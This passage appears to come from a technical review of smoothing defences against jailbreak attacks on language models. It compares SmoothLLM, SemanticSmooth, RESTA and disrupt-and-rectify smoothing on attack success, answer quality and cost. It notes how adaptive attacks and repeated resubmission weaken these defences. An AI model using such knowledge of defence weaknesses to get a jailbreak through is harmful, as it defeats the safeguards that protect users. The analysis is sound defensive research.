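The binomial formula assumes that the safety classifier makes no mistakes and that the copies are independent, which SmoothLLM ensures by drawing them separately. To calculate α, which the formula does not provide, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if k or more of its characters change and succeeds otherwise.

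For a prompt of 168 characters with a 95-character attack string, the average lengths for Llama 2, and k = 5, swap at q = 5% selects 8 characters. α is then about 50%, and the DSP is 62% with ten copies and 59% with twenty. At q = 10%, swap selects 16 characters, α rises to about 99%, and the DSP with ten copies is almost 100%.

Real attacks rarely have such a sharp threshold. Some characters in a string probably matter more than others, and an attack in plain prose has no separate string to break. α also varies between attack prompts, so using its average in the formula can overstate robustness. Suppose α is 100% for half the prompts and 40% for the rest. At N = 10, the average α of 70% gives a DSP of 95%, but the true average DSP is 68%.

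Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, drop the sharp threshold and treat α as a function of q. Their theorem guarantees a DSP of at least 1 − ε if

α(q) ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) ).

This holds for any smoothing defence with independent copies and a majority vote. The bound is loose for small N, although Lin and colleagues call it tight. With N = 10, it requires α to be at least 98% for a DSP of 99%, whereas the binomial formula gives a DSP of 99.4% at α = 80%. The bound cannot guarantee a DSP of 99.4% at this N, because α would have to exceed 100%.

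To find the necessary q, Lin and colleagues also assume that α rises by at least L for each unit of q. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant normally limits how fast a function can change, so it cannot guarantee that α rises at all. Neither paper's theory therefore removes the need to measure α. An evaluator can measure it by sending one perturbed copy of each of many attack prompts at each value of q.

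### What N and q cost

Raising N takes more computation but, as explained earlier, leaves the expected quality of a written answer unchanged. The added delay depends on whether the hardware can process copies in parallel. Robey and colleagues found that going from two copies to ten increased the time per prompt from 3.7 to 4.2 seconds for Vicuna with swap, although the model wrote five times as many responses. For the defence of Lin and colleagues, the same increase in N raised the time from 1.6 to 7.7 seconds.

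Raising q takes no extra computation but damages harmless prompts. The choice of perturbation involves a similar trade-off, since patch leaves more words intact than swap but stops fewer attacks. With q = 10% and N = 2, swap cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that uses meaningless strings, from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna, while patch cut it only to 39.8%.

It therefore makes sense to find the lowest q at which α is well above 50% for most attack prompts, and then to increase N. Using swap perturbations and more than six copies, Robey and colleagues reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. If α is below 50%, adding copies cannot make the defence work, and the operator has to raise q or choose a different method.

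### The tilted vote

The simplest repair is the SmoothLLM variant described earlier, which uses the perturbed copies only for the safety decision and then answers the clean prompt. For its "tilted" vote, Robey and colleagues raise the threshold for an "objectionable" verdict from 1/2 to (N − 1)/N, which the share of objectionable responses can exceed only if all N are objectionable.

Let β be the probability that the classifier marks the response to a perturbed copy of a harmless prompt as objectionable. The user gets the clean-prompt answer unless this happens N times out of N, so

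P(clean-prompt answer) = 1 − βᴺ.

A classifier that detects harmful content should have a β near zero, so almost every harmless prompt would get its clean answer. The keyword test has a much higher β because it marks most helpful replies as objectionable. With N = 10, the user gets the clean answer 89% of the time if β is 80%, but only 26% of the time if β is 97%. The result can also depend on irrelevant wording, because the keyword list for open models includes "Hello!" and "Sorry". A friendly letter may therefore count as acceptable while a clear summary counts as objectionable.

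The rule as written also answers an intact attack prompt if the attack fails in any perturbed copy. With α = 80% and N = 10, the attack almost certainly fails in at least one copy. If it succeeds in all ten, the wrapper returns one of the objectionable responses. The rule therefore gives no protection against an attack that works reliably on the undefended model.

In the reported results on Vicuna, the tilted version reduced the success rate of the PAIR attack from 82% to 43%, compared with 47% for ordinary SmoothLLM. It reduced the success rate of the GCG attack from 58% to zero, compared with 1% for ordinary SmoothLLM. On GPT-3.5, the tilted version reduced PAIR's success rate from 76% to 10%, and ordinary SmoothLLM reduced it to 12%.

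A slightly different rule could produce both these rates and the unchanged quality on IFEval. The wrapper would return the answer to the clean prompt only if the model answered all N copies, and would otherwise return a refusal. An attack would then have to succeed on every copy, while a harmless prompt would get its clean answer if the model refused none of the copies. With the keyword test, this is the published rule with its two verdicts swapped, so the description may contain a mistake. Alternatively, the reported rates may count the verdicts instead of the returned text.

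The June 2024 revision of the paper still contains the contradictory description. The abstract of the 2025 journal version by Robey and colleagues doesn't mention the variant, so an operator should check the full text and the code before using the tilted vote.

### Rewriting the prompt

SemanticSmooth, Ji and colleagues' defence, uses rewrites intended to preserve the prompt's meaning instead of random character changes. The model itself rewrites each copy of the prompt in one of seven ways: correcting spelling, putting verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing or reformatting. A judge then decides whether each response answers or refuses, and the defence returns a response chosen at random from the majority.

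The operations differ in how well they preserve answer quality and block attacks. With Vicuna, correcting the spelling of every copy lowered the IFEval score only slightly, from 46.8% without a defence to 42.9%, but 52% of PAIR attacks succeeded. Summarising reduced the PAIR success rate to 28%, but the IFEval score fell to 29.1%.

In the best version of Ji and colleagues' method, a small network chooses which operations to apply to each prompt. They trained it by rewarding refusals of attacks and correct answers to harmless prompts. It learned to favour summarising and reformatting for attacks, and spelling and tense changes for harmless prompts.

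| Model | Defence | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | None | 100% | 100% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
| | SemanticSmooth | 2% | 20% | 44.2% | 84.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 92% | 86% | 44.7% | 90.4% |
| | SemanticSmooth | 0% | 24% | 31.1% | 81.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | not tested | 92% | 60.8% | 92.7% |
| | SemanticSmooth | not tested | 28% | 58.7% | 90.3% |

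Vicuna and GPT-3.5 lost little, but Llama 2 still lost almost a third of its IFEval score. A model that rewrites prompts poorly may itself remove conditions. The IFEval results may also be somewhat inflated, because the network's training data included other IFEval prompts and other GCG and PAIR attacks. AlpacaEval was not part of the training data, so its results are a better test of unfamiliar requests.

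SemanticSmooth also needs more computation than SmoothLLM. Each copy requires one model call for the rewrite and another for the response, so a prompt takes about 20 calls with N = 10 copies.

### Noise inside the model

Hase and colleagues add noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the text's tokens inside the model, and leave the text itself unchanged. Their defence, RESTA, makes ten noisy versions of the user's message. The model predicts the next token of the answer from each version, and RESTA adds the most common prediction to the answer for all ten. After 20 tokens, the model continues the answer from the clean prompt.

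The vote therefore affects the wording of the answer. Each token is a choice from a fixed list, so combining the choices from many noisy versions of the prompt can correct an error in one of them, as it does with labels. The noisy phase can be short because a model that begins by refusing usually continues to refuse.

Hase and colleagues also ran the same procedure with random characters to find out whether the embedding noise mattered. The table gives their results for Vicuna-13B, where σ is the strength of the embedding noise. A dash means their summary gives no result for that attack.

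| Defence | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47% |
| SmoothLLM, swap at 10% | 7% | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24% |
| Character noise with token voting, patch at 8% | 44% | – | 47.5% | 31.4% |
| Character noise with token voting, insert at 6% | – | 63.4% | 46.1% | 32.3% |
| RESTA, σ = 0.4 | – | 50% | 60.5% | 44.4% |
| RESTA, σ = 0.8 | 9% | – | 57.7% | 31.4% |
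| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

Patch character noise at 8% and RESTA embedding noise at σ = 0.8 gave the same IFEval score, but GCG attacks succeeded 44% of the time against Patch and 9% against RESTA. Both defences used the same voting, so the gain in robustness at that level of quality came from the embedding noise.

The best RESTA setting depended on the attack, but an operator has to choose a setting before knowing which attack they will face. For the summary, Hase and colleagues chose different strengths against GCG and PAIR, and different kinds of embedding noise for some other tests. Of the settings in the table, only σ = 1.0 has results for both GCG and PAIR. It dominates SmoothLLM's default setting, but its lead of 3.5 percentage points on IFEval could be due to chance.

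RESTA's advantage over character noise also disappeared on Llama 2 in the test that needed only 2% character noise. Both methods stopped every attack, and character noise scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval while RESTA scored slightly higher on IFEval. RESTA also requires access to the model's embeddings, so a customer who can only send text to a commercial model cannot use it.

### Removing the noise again

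Denoising means repairing the perturbed input before the model processes it. In image classification, denoised smoothing adds random noise to a picture and then runs a noise-removal program, so the classifier doesn't have to process noisy pictures. Robey and colleagues suggested something similar for SmoothLLM as future work. SelfDenoise, a 2023 method, was an early version for language models, but Hase and colleagues note that it was for classification. Accuracy on class labels would not show whether the method preserves the quality of written answers.

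Lin and colleagues apply the idea to chatbots in disrupt-and-rectify smoothing. The wrapper changes characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then has a model repair it with one of SemanticSmooth's seven operations. If most repaired copies lead to an answer, the wrapper returns the response to the original prompt. Otherwise, it returns one of the refusals. Unlike the tilted vote as published, this rule refuses an attack when most copies lead to refusals.

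The table compares the versions that choose operations with a trained network. AutoDAN-Turbo is another attack in readable prose.

| Model | Defence | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | AutoDAN-Turbo succeeds | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| | SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| | SemanticSmooth | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 35.4% |
| | Disrupt-and-rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |
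| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 19.4% | 32% | 60% | 61.6% |
| | SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 53% | 31.3% |
| | SemanticSmooth | 2.4% | 14% | 46% | 56.2% |
| | Disrupt-and-rectify | 1.0% | 10% | 38% | 58.0% |

Qwen2.5 was released in 2024, after Vicuna and Llama 2, and its result with SmoothLLM is evidence that plain character noise can still halve a newer model's IFEval score.

Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing scored best on every measure in this table, but its lead over SemanticSmooth in quality is small and may come from answering the original prompt rather than a rewritten one. SemanticSmooth might catch up if it also returned the answer to the original prompt after a favourable vote. Lin and colleagues tested their method without the repair step, but report only attack success rates for that comparison.

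If the wrapper works as described, only needless refusals can lower the quality of its answers. The drop from 38.1% to 36.7% on Vicuna would then mean that it refused about 4% of the prompts on which the model would otherwise have succeeded. When the wrapper chose repair operations at random, the score fell to 30.5%, which would mean that it refused about 20% of those prompts. Counting the refusals would test this explanation.

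The vote can also go wrong if the repairs remove the harmful part of an attack prompt. The model may then answer the harmless remainder, and these answers count as votes for responding to the intact prompt.

### Whether the loss is acceptable

Robey and colleagues say that SmoothLLM reduces answer quality modestly and that the loss is manageable up to q = 5%. Ji and colleagues call the trade-off from changing characters "unfavorable" and warn that a model may no longer understand harmless requests. Lin and colleagues argue that it is hard to balance safety and helpfulness by perturbing prompts without repairing them.

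These judgements conflict less than they seem to. Ji and colleagues measured the loss at q = 10%, where Robey and colleagues also acknowledge that quality suffers. The comparisons also differ, since Robey and colleagues mainly compared SmoothLLM with leaving a model undefended, at a time when they knew of no effective defence, while later researchers compared it with newer defences.

The expected cost of a defence depends on how many harmless answers it spoils and how many attacks it lets through:

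cost = (harmless prompts × share spoiled × cost of a bad answer) + (attacks × attack success rate × cost of a successful attack).

This example assumes a service that receives 100,000 prompts a day, 100 of them PAIR attacks. It uses Ji and colleagues' results for Vicuna-13B and treats the drop in IFEval score as the share of answers spoiled. A bad answer does 1 unit of harm. The last three columns give the daily harm, in thousands of units, if a successful attack does 10, 1,000 or 10,000 units of harm.

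| Option | Answers spoiled | Attacks that succeed | Attack costs 10 | Attack costs 1,000 | Attack costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| SmoothLLM, swap | 28,072 | 46 | 29 | 74 | 488 |
| SemanticSmooth | 2,597 | 20 | 3 | 23 | 203 |
| Erase-and-check | 23,876 | 10 | 24 | 34 | 124 |

If a successful attack is only ten times as harmful as a bad answer, using no defence leads to the least expected harm. SemanticSmooth is best when an attack is 1,000 times as harmful, and erase-and-check when it is 10,000 times. SmoothLLM is never the best of the four options, but it is better than no defence once a successful attack is more than about 520 times as harmful as a bad answer, so an operator with no other defence available might reasonably use it.

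Making attacks ten times as common would have almost the same effect as making each successful attack ten times as harmful. If bad answers did more harm, for example because the service sends payment reminders that nobody checks, the comparison would more strongly favour no defence or SemanticSmooth. The example leaves out computation and suits requests with exact conditions. For general advice, the share of spoiled answers would probably be lower.

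The trade-off also depends on the type of attack. Swap stopped every GCG attack on Vicuna, while SemanticSmooth let 2% through. In the example, swap would prevent two more successful attacks a day but spoil about 25,500 more answers, so it would be the better choice only if one successful attack did more harm than about 12,700 spoiled answers.

A perplexity filter, which rejects prompts that a language model finds too unpredictable, is a better alternative if GCG is the only concern. When Lin and colleagues tested one on Vicuna-7B, it cut GCG's success rate from 95.2% to zero and lowered the IFEval score by only 0.4 percentage points. The filter was almost useless against PAIR, whose attacks still succeeded 96% of the time.

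### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Most of these robustness figures come from fixed attacks, in which the researchers created prompts against the undefended model and then sent the same prompts to the defended one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts the prompts to the defence. Ji and colleagues ran both kinds of test on Vicuna. The AutoDAN attack here predates AutoDAN-Turbo.

| Defence | PAIR, fixed | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN, fixed | AutoDAN, adaptive |
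|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 100% | 90% |
| SmoothLLM, swap | 46% | 48% | 56% | 56% |
| SemanticSmooth | 20% | 34% | 26% | 42% |

The fixed set apparently contained only prompts that had already worked on the undefended model, which would explain the rates of 100%. PAIR's success rate against SemanticSmooth, as a share of its rate against the undefended model, rose from 20% with fixed attacks to 45% with adaptive ones. SemanticSmooth's lead over swap shrank from 26 to 14 percentage points, and with 50 prompts per test, a lead that small could be due to chance.

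Lin and colleagues found a smaller change for disrupt-and-rectify smoothing on Vicuna-7B, from 20% with fixed PAIR prompts to 22% with adaptive ones. PAIR was the only adaptive attack they used. Robey and colleagues adapted GCG to attack SmoothLLM and found it no stronger than before. However, their adaptation targeted a substitute for SmoothLLM that changes whole tokens instead of characters, so an attack aimed at the actual defence might do better.

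Attackers can also submit the same prompt repeatedly. SmoothLLM makes new random copies each time, so an attack that fails once may succeed later. With a DSP of 99.4%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 47%.

Small test sets can hide remaining weaknesses too. Zero successes in 50 attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. The effective number of attacks may be even smaller, because test sets contain near-duplicates. Robey and colleagues note that 24 of the 520 requests in their main attack collection are nearly identical requests for bomb-building instructions. An evaluator should therefore plot results for adaptive attacks beside those for fixed attacks, give the number of distinct requests behind each point, and state how many attempts each attack was allowed.
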